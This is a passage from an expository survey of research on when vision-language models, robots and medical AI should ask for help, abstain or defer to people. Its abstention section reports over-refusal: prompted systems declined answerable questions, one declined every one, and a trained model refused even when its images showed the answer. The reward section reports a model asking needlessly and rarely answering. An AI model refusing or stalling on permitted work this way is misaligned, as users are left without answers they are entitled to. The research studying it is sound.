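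Three models mostly stopped choosing requests that made no sense. The share of requests fell by 60% for the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT, 86% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OV and 90% for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3. All three had made few requests before and had tended to abstain. The models that had asked more kept choosing requests that made no sense. For the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT, the share of requests rose from 37% to 49%.

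De Min and colleagues conclude that the models that asked often did so because they were less inclined to abstain. If a model avoids the option "I cannot tell" and no answer looks likely, its only remaining option is to make a request. The request will sometimes reveal the object, which raises the score. The models that asked less often were better at telling useful requests from useless ones but seldom used that ability. Counting requests therefore can't show whether a model can tell which requests would help, and a test should include some requests that cannot work.

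### Hints, history and examples

The easiest remedy would be to tell the model that it may ask for a better view. For example, the system prompt in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) lets an assistant request a new picture from a different angle when it cannot solve the problem at first.

In the multiple-choice test, De Min and colleagues added a hint suited to each dataset, such as the advice that moving the obstacle might reveal the object. With the hint, the models made an average of 1.9 more requests per sample, and accuracy rose from 17.5% to 25.8%, still no better than choosing at random. In 16% of cases the models kept making requests until they had none left, sometimes even after they had been shown a clear view.

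The one large exception to the average was o4-mini. Its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 55.7% with hints, and it made only 1.3 requests per sample, so it could evidently use the advice well.

Hints had more effect on free-form replies, where the prompt included an invitation to tell the user how to help. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model made a useful request on 39.5% of the samples, up from 7.0%. This time size mattered, and useful requests increased with each step up in size in all three model families tested at several sizes. But the requests were mostly of the easier kinds. The same Qwen model requested more detail on 83% of the sketches and requested that the obstacle be moved on 64% of the hidden objects. When the question required a different angle on a product, as with the carton whose date is on the far side, it requested one only 1% of the time, and no open model did so on more than 6% of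 these samples.

When models could see the earlier turns of the conversation, their requests rose from 0.5 to 1.8 per sample, but their accuracy fell by about 7 points because they tended to repeat earlier requests. The researchers also tried giving models worked examples of successful episodes on two of the datasets, with mixed results. On the hidden objects, accuracy was 6.7% with one example and 12.0% with three. Some models copied the answer from the example, and others kept asking until the episode ended.

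### Training a model to ask

De Min and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two of the weaker models, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on about 27,000 examples from the sketches and cropped photographs, some with a clear view and some without. The method, Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores responses in groups, as in the training that He and colleagues modified. The model produces eight responses to the same image and question, and a fixed rule gives each one a reward. Training then makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

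| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 |
| Request that applies to the image | r, set to 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0 in different runs |
| Anything else, including a wrong answer or an abstention | 0 |

The researchers explain on the project's web page that they did not use labelled examples because someone would have to decide the correct response for every frame. The correct response depends on the model, since one with better perception can recognise an object earlier in the sequence. With rewards, each model can learn when its own view is good enough.

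The reward for a valid request, r, controls how readily the model asks. If the model has probability p of answering correctly, answering earns p on average, so it should answer when p is greater than r. At r = 0.5 it should ask only when it is less than 50% confident, and at r = 0.75 when it is less than 75% confident. At r = 1.0 a valid request always earns at least as much as an answer, so nothing discourages needless requests.

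This is the earlier decision rule in another form. A request reward of r sets the same confidence threshold as a mistake penalty of c = r/(1 − r), so a reward of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a reward of 0.75 to a penalty of 3. The medicine label in the previous section required more than 95% confidence, so r would have to be about 0.95.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B behaved much as this predicts. It averaged 0.9 requests per sample at r = 0.5, 1.2 at r = 0.75 and 15.1 at r = 1.0. At that last setting it rarely answered, and its accuracy on the tutorial videos fell to 5.4%, below where it had started. LLaVA-NeXT made only 3.7 requests per sample at r = 1.0, and its accuracy rose to 40.7%, from 4.5% before training. An equal reward for asking is therefore risky, though it doesn't make every model perform worse.

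The next table gives Qwen's accuracy before and after training at r = 0.75.

| Scenario | Used in training? | Before | After | With a clear view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | Yes | 7.9% | 46.2% | 65.5% |
| Cropped photographs | Yes | 6.3% | 49.4% | 96.0% |
| Hidden objects | No | 0.0% | 13.6% | 100.0% |
| Blocked video frames | No | 9.5% | 38.1% | 78.6% |
| Products from a poor angle | No | 4.9% | 17.4% | 51.7% |
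| Corrupted pictures | No | 35.9% | 50.1% | 91.5% |
| Tutorial videos | No | 12.4% | 55.6% | 84.8% |
| Average | | 11.0% | 38.6% | 81.2% |

Accuracy rose in all five scenarios that the model had never seen in training, so it learned a more general skill than asking for more pencil strokes. Both trained models also beat every untrained model in the standard test. Neither beat o4-mini with hints, which suggests that a stronger model with a good prompt may need less training.

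The remaining gap is widest for the hidden objects. After training, Qwen averaged only 0.2 requests on these, although a full view takes seven. A likely reason is that the researchers trained on single turns to save computation, so the model was rewarded for making a request and never had to follow one through. A reward for the eventual answer, minus a small penalty for each request, would match the user's interests more closely. De Min and colleagues tried rewards that depended on the model's confidence and on how much a request increased it. They report that this generally improved performance, but they left it out of the paper as too elaborate for a baseline.

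The reward also gives the model no reason to abstain, because abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. This does no harm on ProactiveBench, where a clearer view always exists. But someone holding a carton whose date has rubbed off needs an assistant that can stop asking and say the date is unreadable. Training for that would need images for which no request to the user would help, like the mismatched pairs Liu and colleagues used, and a reward for recognising them.

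### What requests cost the user

A robot can move its own camera, but an assistant on a phone has to ask a person to move it. In Garg and colleagues' survey of blind and low-vision people, two-thirds of those who answered the question said that taking a good photograph was the hardest part of getting a description. Some had other disabilities that made it hard to hold a camera steady or turn an object.

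Users give mixed reviews to the camera guidance in existing apps. Microsoft's Seeing AI app beeps to help users bring an object or its barcode into view. Fourteen respondents praised this and 27 had mixed or negative experiences, with one calling it "a game of hot and cold". Others said it pushed them to fit the whole object into the frame when they needed only a small part. Be My AI comments on a photograph after the user has taken it, and 26 of the 47 people who discussed this feature liked it. The others often said they had to work out how to fix the photograph by trial and error.

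Participants in *Say It My Way* received generic advice, such as holding the camera steady or making sure the room was well lit, which often missed the real problem. Almost all preferred to ask their question before taking the photograph or along with it. If someone has already asked about protein content, the assistant can direct them to the nutrition panel from the start, which may save a round of photographs.

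Garg and colleagues argue that developers should improve the models before asking more of users. In their test, people could identify every product, so asking for a better picture would have made the user compensate for the model's poor reading. When only part of the answer is legible, as with the medicine whose name can be read but whose strength cannot, they also recommend giving that part so the user can decide whether to take another photograph.

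More questions don't reliably produce better results in other settings either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as models asked more questions on software tasks, success levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of the questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52% of its sessions on simulated office work and succeeded in 3%. Claude asked far less often and succeeded in 11%. Two models are too few to show that the questions did harm.

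### When to stop asking

An assistant should ask again only while the expected improvement in its answer exceeds the burden on the user. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure for text-based tasks such as booking flights. The model lists possible questions, estimates the likely replies to each, and calculates how much better its final choice would be after hearing them. It then subtracts the burden of asking. If the result for the best question is positive, the model asks it; otherwise it acts on what it knows. This procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

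With photographs, each failure is also evidence that the next attempt will fail. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for an AI agent that searches records for a missing detail, and it fits repeated photographs equally well. Let p be the probability that the carton has a readable date at all, and α the probability that any one new photograph captures it if it does. After k failures, the probability that the next photograph works is

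pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

Suppose p is 0.8 and α is 0.5. As in the earlier carton example, a successful photograph is worth 0.75, each request is a loss of 0.1 to the user, and giving up is worth 0.

| Failed photographs so far | Chance that the next one works | Value of asking once more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.200 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.150 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.088 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.025 |
| 4 | 10% | −0.025 |

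The assistant should give up after four failures. If each request carries a penalty of 0.2, perhaps because holding the phone steady is painful for the user, it should give up after two. It should also stop after two if it can defer to someone in the kitchen, which was worth 0.40 in the earlier example, because a third photograph then has a lower expected value than deferring.

The formula assumes that each photograph is a fresh attempt with the same chance of success. If the assistant repeats the same vague advice, the next photograph will probably fail for the same reason, so the assistant should stop asking sooner. A specific instruction, such as to move a thumb off the last digit, raises α and makes the first request more valuable. If that request fails, the assistant has more reason to think the date is unreadable.

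Asking may also change how people treat the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people read responses from a language model that contained an error. When the model had asked a clarifying question, they agreed with the faulty passage 66% of the time and reported the error 30% of the time. When it had not, they agreed 57% of the time and reported the error 38% of the time. The differences are modest for 180 responses in each group, and the task involved no images. Still, someone who has just taken three photographs at the assistant's request may reasonably assume it now has what it needs. If the last digit of the date is still unclear in the third photograph, the assistant should say so when it reads out the rest.

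## A robot that has seen only part of a room

Unlike an assistant on a phone, a robot can go to another room and look. In embodied question answering, a robot moves through a building and answers questions from what its camera has recorded. Most tests use simulated or scanned buildings. In one version of the task, the robot answers from a fixed recording. In the other, it chooses where to go, within a limited number of steps, and decides when it has seen enough to answer.

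Suppose someone asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, and the robot has never been in the bathroom. If it guesses "dry", the person may slip. A robot that can move should go and look, and one that has only a recording should say it hasn't seen the bathroom. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use this example in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* to argue that such robots must be able to abstain. Researchers who built earlier tests mostly assumed every question had an answer.

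### Five reasons to abstain

To find out how often people ask questions a robot can't answer, Wu and colleagues showed 50 people videos filmed by a camera moving through buildings and collected 500 questions. Two annotators tried to answer each question from the video, and a third expert reviewed conflicting answers. They judged 32.4% of the questions unanswerable. The participants didn't live in these buildings or need the answers, so the share may differ in daily use.

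The researchers then built a benchmark called AbstainEQA and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. Annotators watched the videos and wrote 1,636 questions that the footage could not settle, covering five reasons to abstain. The benchmark pairs these with 1,636 answerable questions from an older test, OpenEQA. The table shows how often two models and a group of people abstained on each kind of question.

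| Reason to abstain | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone would have to touch or open something | What is in the cabinet beneath the TV? | 25.1% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| The question fits several things | What is painted in the picture? (There are several pictures.) | 3.7% | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | Is the air conditioner optimally situated? | 13.4% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
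| The footage lacks the information | Who repaired the stair railing? | 51.9% | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| The premise is false | Is there room on the round dining table to eat? (The table is rectangular.) | 13.2% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| All five | | 22.2% | 42.8% | 91.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the six models in the main comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on only 1.0% of the unanswerable questions, about as rarely as it did under an ordinary prompt in Madhusudhan and colleagues' test. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tests models on robot instructions that call for abstention, and the small models GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano abstained on 10% to 13% of them.

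The low scores on questions that could refer to several things partly reflect how the test counts answers. GPT-4o graded the replies and was told to count any reply that offered a possible answer as a failure to abstain, even if it was hedged or listed several possibilities. A robot that described all three pictures on the wall would therefore fail, although the user might be satisfied.

Like other tests of abstention, AbstainEQA gives a robot the same credit for just declining to answer as for a more useful reply, such as asking which picture the user means or pointing out that the table is rectangular.

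Annotators also marked the frames that explain why a question has no answer, which Wu and colleagues call cause frames. For "What is the object on the wall?", the marked frames show the various objects it could mean. For the answerable question "What is the white object on the wall above the TV?", they show the air conditioner, which is the answer. A tester could use these frames to check whether a model abstained for the right reason, but the published scores measure only whether it abstained.

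### Prompts that make the robot refuse everything

Wu and colleagues tried two prompts that encouraged abstention. In the coarse prompt, they told the model that the question might require abstention and asked it to decide whether to respond or abstain. In the detailed prompt, they told it not to guess, defined the five reasons and listed typical trigger words such as "inside" and "nearest". They tested both prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered from recordings, and on HM-EQA, a system that explores. The false abstention rates below are calculated from the published figures.

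| System and prompt | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Recording, ordinary prompt | 28.6% | 8.6% |
| Recording, coarse prompt | 75.9% | 57.6% |
| Recording, detailed prompt | 61.9% | 41.2% |
| Exploring, ordinary prompt | 27.2% | 20.7% |
| Exploring, coarse prompt | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Exploring, detailed prompt | 99.5% | 100% |

With the detailed prompt, the exploring system declined every answerable question. With the recordings, the model's decisions about whether to answer stayed around 60% correct under both prompts. The prompts mostly made the model decline more often, but not much better at choosing which questions to decline. Asking models to reason at length didn't help either. The largest Qwen3-VL model declined 31.3% of the unanswerable questions without extended reasoning and 21.7% with it.

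Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples produced much better scores, but evidently by teaching it to recognise the different wording that annotators had used for unanswerable questions. On a held-out set, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 27% to 83%, and 89% of its refusals were correct. These results hardly changed when the researchers swapped in random images or trained a version on the text alone, and a simple classifier that used only the words in the question did about as well.

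A model trained on AbstainEQA answered "I don't know" to "What brand is the monitor?" whether or not the HP logo was visible. In a real building, such a model can decline to answer even when its images show the answer. A high score after training on AbstainEQA is therefore weak evidence that a model checks what the camera saw.

### Searching for an answer that isn't there

A robot that fails to recognise an unanswerable question may also waste time searching. Wu and colleagues made 184 questions for an exploring robot unanswerable, keeping the target object the same so that the ideal route didn't change. The robot reached the target 77.2% of the time with the original questions and 61.4% of the time with the unanswerable versions, while the average number of frames it processed rose from 35.9 to 51.4.

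The average distance rose only from 7.8 to 8.3, although among 100 successful runs, 44 routes became longer and 40 shorter. The supplement to *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* breaks these changes down by reason, in percentages converted here to counts. When the information was missing, 10 of 13 routes became longer, as did 10 of 14 when the robot would have had to touch something. When the question could refer to several things, 18 of 35 routes became shorter, often because the robot had no clear destination and stopped early.

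The robot therefore often kept looking when no view could help, and sometimes stopped early when it could have learned where to go by asking the user a short question. The counts for each reason are small, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

### Hidden objects and misleading angles

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the question the same and change the view, which avoids the problem of revealing wording. Their test, SpatialUncertain, uses 240 simulated indoor scenes and 10,322 questions about objects' visibility, location, distance, and size or shape.

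The researchers first rendered each scene with a clear view of the target object. For the hidden-object cases, they put another object between the camera and the target, such as a storage cabinet in front of a coffee table. If the target is completely hidden, the model can still answer that it isn't visible, but the correct answer to a question about its position, distance or size is "Cannot determine". If part of the target is visible, the model should answer those questions.

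The misleading angles come from moving the camera towards one of two objects of the same kind and similar size, such as two chairs. Both remain in view, but the nearer one looks larger. The first version of the paper treated questions about size and shape as unanswerable from these angles.

On average, the eight models chose "Cannot determine" for about 30% of the unanswerable questions about hidden objects. For misleading angles, the abstract reports a figure below 10%, but the scores in the results table average 18%, ranging from 1% for InternVL3-8B to 42% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

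Someone who understands perspective can sometimes work out the true sizes, for instance from where the chairs stand on the floor. The revised paper no longer treats these questions as unanswerable and records whether the model gave the true size relation, abstained, or went by appearance. On a sample of 300, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the true relation 33.7% of the time, abstained 6.7% and went by appearance 53.4%. It abstained far more often, 79.3% of the time, when it received the same questions without the misleading images.

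The same mistake occurs with real photographs. Zhang and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash photographs of 35 pairs of household objects. Each pair was photographed from two positions, one closer to each object. On 23 pairs, the model contradicted itself about which object was larger, each time choosing the one that looked bigger in the picture. At least one answer for each of those pairs must be wrong, so finding these errors didn't require measuring the objects.

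### Precision and recall of abstention

Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. Suppose 22 of 100 questions are unanswerable, and the model abstains on 20 questions, 11 of which are unanswerable. Its recall is 11 out of 22, or 50%, and its precision is 11 out of 20, or 55%. If the model always abstained on this set, its recall would be 100% but its precision would be 22%.

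The next table covers four models on the hidden-object questions, of which 22% were unanswerable. The last column again follows from the published figures.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 41.9% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 61.8% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 52.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.4% | 62.9% | 1% |

None of the eight models exceeded 55% on both measures, and Gemini 3 Flash came closest. GPT-5-mini had the highest precision, but only because it rarely abstained. Precision also depends on how many unanswerable questions a test contains, so the false abstention rate is easier to compare across tests.

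No model exceeded 55% on both measures for the misleading angles either. Of the questions, 46.6% involved a misleading angle, as did 46.8% of those GPT-4o abstained on, so it was about as likely to abstain when the angle was misleading as when it wasn't. Only 33.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's abstentions were on misleading angles, so it abstained more often on the good ones.

### Choosing the view that would help

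ProactiveBench tested whether models would request a better view, while Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could recognise one among five views of the same two objects. Only one view, taken at an equal distance from both objects, allowed a fair comparison of their sizes, so choosing at random would score 20%. For the results in the second column below, the model first saw only the misleading view and received the five options only if it declined to answer.

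| Model | Picks the helpful view | Abstains, then picks it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.6% | 8.6% |
| Random choice | 20.0% | 4.0% |

The other three models were at or near chance on the first task. GPT-5.4 could usually recognise the helpful view, but it seldom abstained on the misleading one, so it rarely reached the point of choosing a view. A robot built on it might search well if something else signalled that its current view was inadequate.

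Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on hidden objects alone, on misleading angles alone, and on both, and training on both helped most. Before training, the model correctly declined to answer 41.0% of the unanswerable hidden-object questions in the held-out scenes. Training on misleading angles alone reduced this to 7.7%, while training on both raised it to 62.8%. Accuracy on the answerable questions in those scenes also rose, from 49.9% to 70.3%, so the model wasn't simply refusing more. On the misleading angles, however, the trained model in the revised paper abstained 86.2% of the time and corrected for perspective to give the true size relation only 13.8% of the time.

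### Asking for help at a calibrated rate

The rule for deciding when to answer depends on the model's confidence, but models' confidence estimates are unreliable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that works even if the model's probabilities are wrong. It uses the probabilities the model gave to the right option in past cases, rather than taking a stated 80% at face value.

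Suppose a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model lists up to four possible actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

Before using the robot, the researchers collect calibration cases, which are similar situations where they know the right option. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. With n cases and an allowed error rate of ε, the cutoff is the score in position

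k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up,

counting from the smallest. With 99 cases and a 90% target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, an option survives when its probability is at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

| Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | All other options together | What survives | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Plastic | Uses the plastic bowl |
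| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Plastic and metal | Asks which bowl |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30, none above 0.20 | Plastic | Uses the plastic bowl |

The robot asks when more than one option survives. Ren and colleagues also have it ask if none does.

This works because the new case's score, though still unknown, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, provided the case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right option stays on the list. If the person always picks correctly from the remaining options, the robot chooses the right action at least 90% of the time.

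In the third row, the only surviving option has a probability of 0.45, while the decision rule with a penalty of 4 would require 80% confidence. The conformal method doesn't guarantee a confidence level for an individual case, and it doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be, such as melting a bowl or ruining a microwave. Its 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and over all cases, including easy ones and ones where a person helps. With 99 calibration cases, the true rate for a particular set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, so Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cutoff.

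In their test with a robot in an office kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, compared with 62% without help. It asked for help in 67% of trials, while a simpler method with the same success rate asked in 81%. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, also reached the target in a test without the physical robot, but it needed help 86% of the time.

A poor model can meet the target by asking constantly. Suppose a robot confidently gives wrong answers about rooms it hasn't visited, and this happens in 10 of the 99 calibration cases. The 90th smallest score is then close to 1, so almost every option is kept and the robot asks nearly every time. Calibration can limit the errors, but the robot will ask selectively only if its model can tell which rooms it has seen.

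Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the language model correctly describes the objects present. A bowl hidden behind a cereal box may never appear among the options. They assume, too, that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were correct, but it completed only 76% of the tasks.

### Why a new building breaks the guarantee

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Random cases from the same set of buildings meet this condition, but cases from a new building may not. If the new building's layout or furniture is unfamiliar, the model may more often give the right option a probability below 0.28. The old cutoff would then discard the right option more than 10% of the time, and the procedure would not warn the user.

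Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, measured this for robots that follow directions through buildings. At each step, the robot chooses where to go next or decides to stop. The steps aren't independent, because a wrong turn changes what the robot sees afterwards. Even if they were, a robot that kept the right option 95% of the time at each step would keep it at all ten steps of a route only about 60% of the time. The researchers therefore gave each calibration route one score, taken from its worst step, much as Ren and colleagues had done for plans with several steps. They also adjusted the scores so that the robot keeps more options when it is less confident.

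When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes on which the robot kept the right option at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When the researchers calibrated in buildings the model knew from training and tested in new ones, that share fell below the target in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The average share of steps on which the robot kept the right option stayed above the target, but it often kept many options. With a 90% target, the navigation model DUET kept an average of 6.7 options, compared with 2.6 under ordinary calibration.

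Feliren and colleagues then simulated asking for help in the new buildings, with DUET asking whenever the number of surviving options exceeded a limit.

| When the robot asks | Share of decisions on which it asks | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 options survive | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 options survive | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 option survives | 68.7% | 98.8% |

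The helper was a simulator that had complete information about the building and always gave correct answers, so a human helper would probably do worse. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to these assisted routes either, because each answer changes what the robot sees next.

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate in the new building. A 90% target needs at least nine labelled cases, because with fewer the formula keeps every option, and a stable cutoff needs many more. Labelling 400 cases took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. That may be reasonable for a hospital or warehouse, but it's a lot to ask of someone who has just bought a household robot.

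### Fewer requests, and requests of the right kind

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) tries to make the requests for help less frequent. It recomputes the cutoff periodically while training the language model, and adds a penalty when a wrong option survives along with the right one, which teaches the model to separate them. When the right option doesn't survive, the penalty is close to zero and the model learns mainly from ordinary training on the correct answer. Robots trained this way asked for help less often than those trained with earlier methods. The method still needs calibration cases that resemble the tasks the robot will face.

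*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that uses the remaining options to decide what kind of help to request. The system samples several possible movements, predicts their results, and has a vision-language model choose among descriptions of those results or pick "none of the above". If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and demonstrate the movement, and learns from it. This approach relies less on the earlier assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses, and it requests a demonstration, the most demanding kind of help, only when a spoken answer wouldn't help.

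## Breast screening that leaves doubtful scans to radiologists

Breast screening programmes have tried a form of deferral on hundreds of thousands of women. In Germany, a screening examination consists of four X-rays, called mammograms, which two radiologists read independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague. If the suspicion remains, the woman returns for further tests, such as an ultrasound or magnified X-rays. Recalling her is a way of asking for another view, and most recalls are false alarms.

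*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared screening with and without AI software in 461,818 women aged 50 to 69. The study, known as PRAIM, involved 119 radiologists at 12 German sites and ran from July 2021 to February 2023. Overall, about 42 of every 1,000 women had to return for tests, and about 6 had cancer.

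### How the software sorts the scans

The software, Vara MG, scores each examination from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. It labels only the examinations it can classify with confidence.

| The software's assessment | Share of examinations | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently normal | 56.7% | A "normal" tag in the worklist, before opening the scan |
| Uncertain | About 42% | No label |
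| Confidently suspicious | 1.5% | An alert marking the suspicious area, but only after the radiologist has judged the scan normal |

When the software leaves a scan unlabelled, it in effect defers to the radiologist. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) had proposed going further, by letting the software decide the cases it is confident about on its own and refer the rest to radiologists. In PRAIM, radiologists still read every scan.

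The next table gives the main results, adjusted for differences between the groups.

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The difference in recalls is small enough to be due to chance. The software showed its alert on 2,233 scans that a radiologist had judged normal. Radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of these, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts were rejected also had cancer.

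Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Some of these tumours would never have spread, so finding them can lead to needless treatment. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Radiologists chose when to use it

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists decided for each scan whether to use the software, and they could see the "normal" tag before deciding. Some read the scans tagged "normal" with the software and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious areas. This shifted cancers into the comparison group.

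Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during the study and changed their analysis plan. They weighted the results so that both groups had a similar mix of radiologists and of scans tagged normal. The adjustment changed the results substantially. Before it, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the software group had a higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4.

Several checks support the adjusted figures. In one, the researchers applied the same method to a placebo comparison, where the software could have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the weighting accounted only for whether a scan was tagged "normal", and some untagged scans are far more suspicious than others. If radiologists moved the most suspicious ones to their usual viewer, the study would understate how much the software helps to find cancer. Some of the researchers work for Vara,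 which makes the software.

### Learning when to defer

Vara chose its cut-offs to tag about 60% of scans as normal and raise alerts on about 1.5%. A system can instead learn its cut-offs by comparing the AI's mistakes with the radiologist's, which researchers call learning to defer. The decision rule at the start compared the AI's confidence with a fixed cut-off, but in learning to defer the cut-off also depends on how well the radiologist does on the same kind of case.

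CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, is a well-known example. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) first described it, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in July 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. It doesn't use the scans themselves. It can therefore work with a commercial product whose inner workings are secret or which regulators don't allow anyone to modify.

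The aim is to maximise

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity,

where sensitivity is the share of cancers caught, specificity is the share of healthy women cleared, and λ sets the balance between them. At a given score z, let f₁ be the proportion of women with cancer who get that score and f₀ the proportion of healthy women who do. Let m be the share of those cancers that the radiologist would miss, and r the share of those healthy women that the radiologist would recall.

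Below its own cut-off, the AI clears everyone. Deferring then catches some cancers but recalls some healthy women, so it is better when

λf₁(1 − m) > (1 − λ)f₀r.

Above the cut-off, the AI recalls everyone. Deferring then spares some healthy women but misses some cancers, so it is better when

(1 − λ)f₀(1 − r) > λf₁m.

Few past cases share exactly the same score, so CoDoC smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores. When CoDoC had fewer than about 1,000 cases to learn from, smoothing worked better on new patients than searching for the cut-offs that had done best on past patients.

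### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer. The AI recalls everyone with a score above 0.5. All the figures are invented.

| AI score | Women | Cancers | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 6,000 | 2 | 2 missed, 0 needless recalls | 1 missed, 90 needless recalls | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3,000 | 10 | 10 missed, 0 needless recalls | 3 missed, 120 needless recalls | Radiologist |
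| 0.5 to 0.9 | 900 | 18 | 0 missed, 882 needless recalls | 5 missed, 150 needless recalls | Radiologist |
| 0.9 to 1 | 100 | 30 | 0 missed, 70 needless recalls | 4 missed, 30 needless recalls | AI |

If a missed cancer is as bad as 50 needless recalls, the AI's penalty in the lowest range is 2 × 50 = 100 and the radiologist's is 50 + 90 = 140, so the AI should decide. In the next range, the AI's penalty is 500 and the radiologist's is 270, so the AI should defer. The same calculation for the other two ranges completes the last column.

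| Who decides | Cancers missed | Needless recalls | Total penalty | Scans the radiologist reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 12 | 952 | 1,552 | 0 |
| Radiologist alone | 13 | 390 | 1,040 | 10,000 |
| AI at both ends, radiologist in the middle | 10 | 340 | 840 | 3,900 |

The AI and radiologists together miss fewer cancers and recall fewer healthy women than either alone. This result depends on how heavily a missed cancer is penalized relative to a needless recall. If a missed cancer were as bad as more than 90 needless recalls, radiologists should also read the scans in the lowest range.

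Dvijotham and colleagues found a similar gain in records from 25,856 British women. The usual process, with two readers and sometimes a third, caught 67.6% of the cancers and cleared 96.1% of the healthy women. With CoDoC deferring to that process, those figures rose to 68.3% and 96.9%, and the average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

These results are based on radiologists' past decisions, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical. The radiologists read the scans without knowing that an AI would later defer some of them, and the calculation assumes they would have decided the same way if they had known.

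### When the person is no better

Deferring improves accuracy only if the person does better than the AI on the deferred cases, and sometimes there are no such cases to find. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, used to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems but not the two best. One of those two caught 91.9% of the tuberculosis cases and cleared 67.9% of the people without the disease, while the radiologists caught 89.4% and cleared 62.4%.

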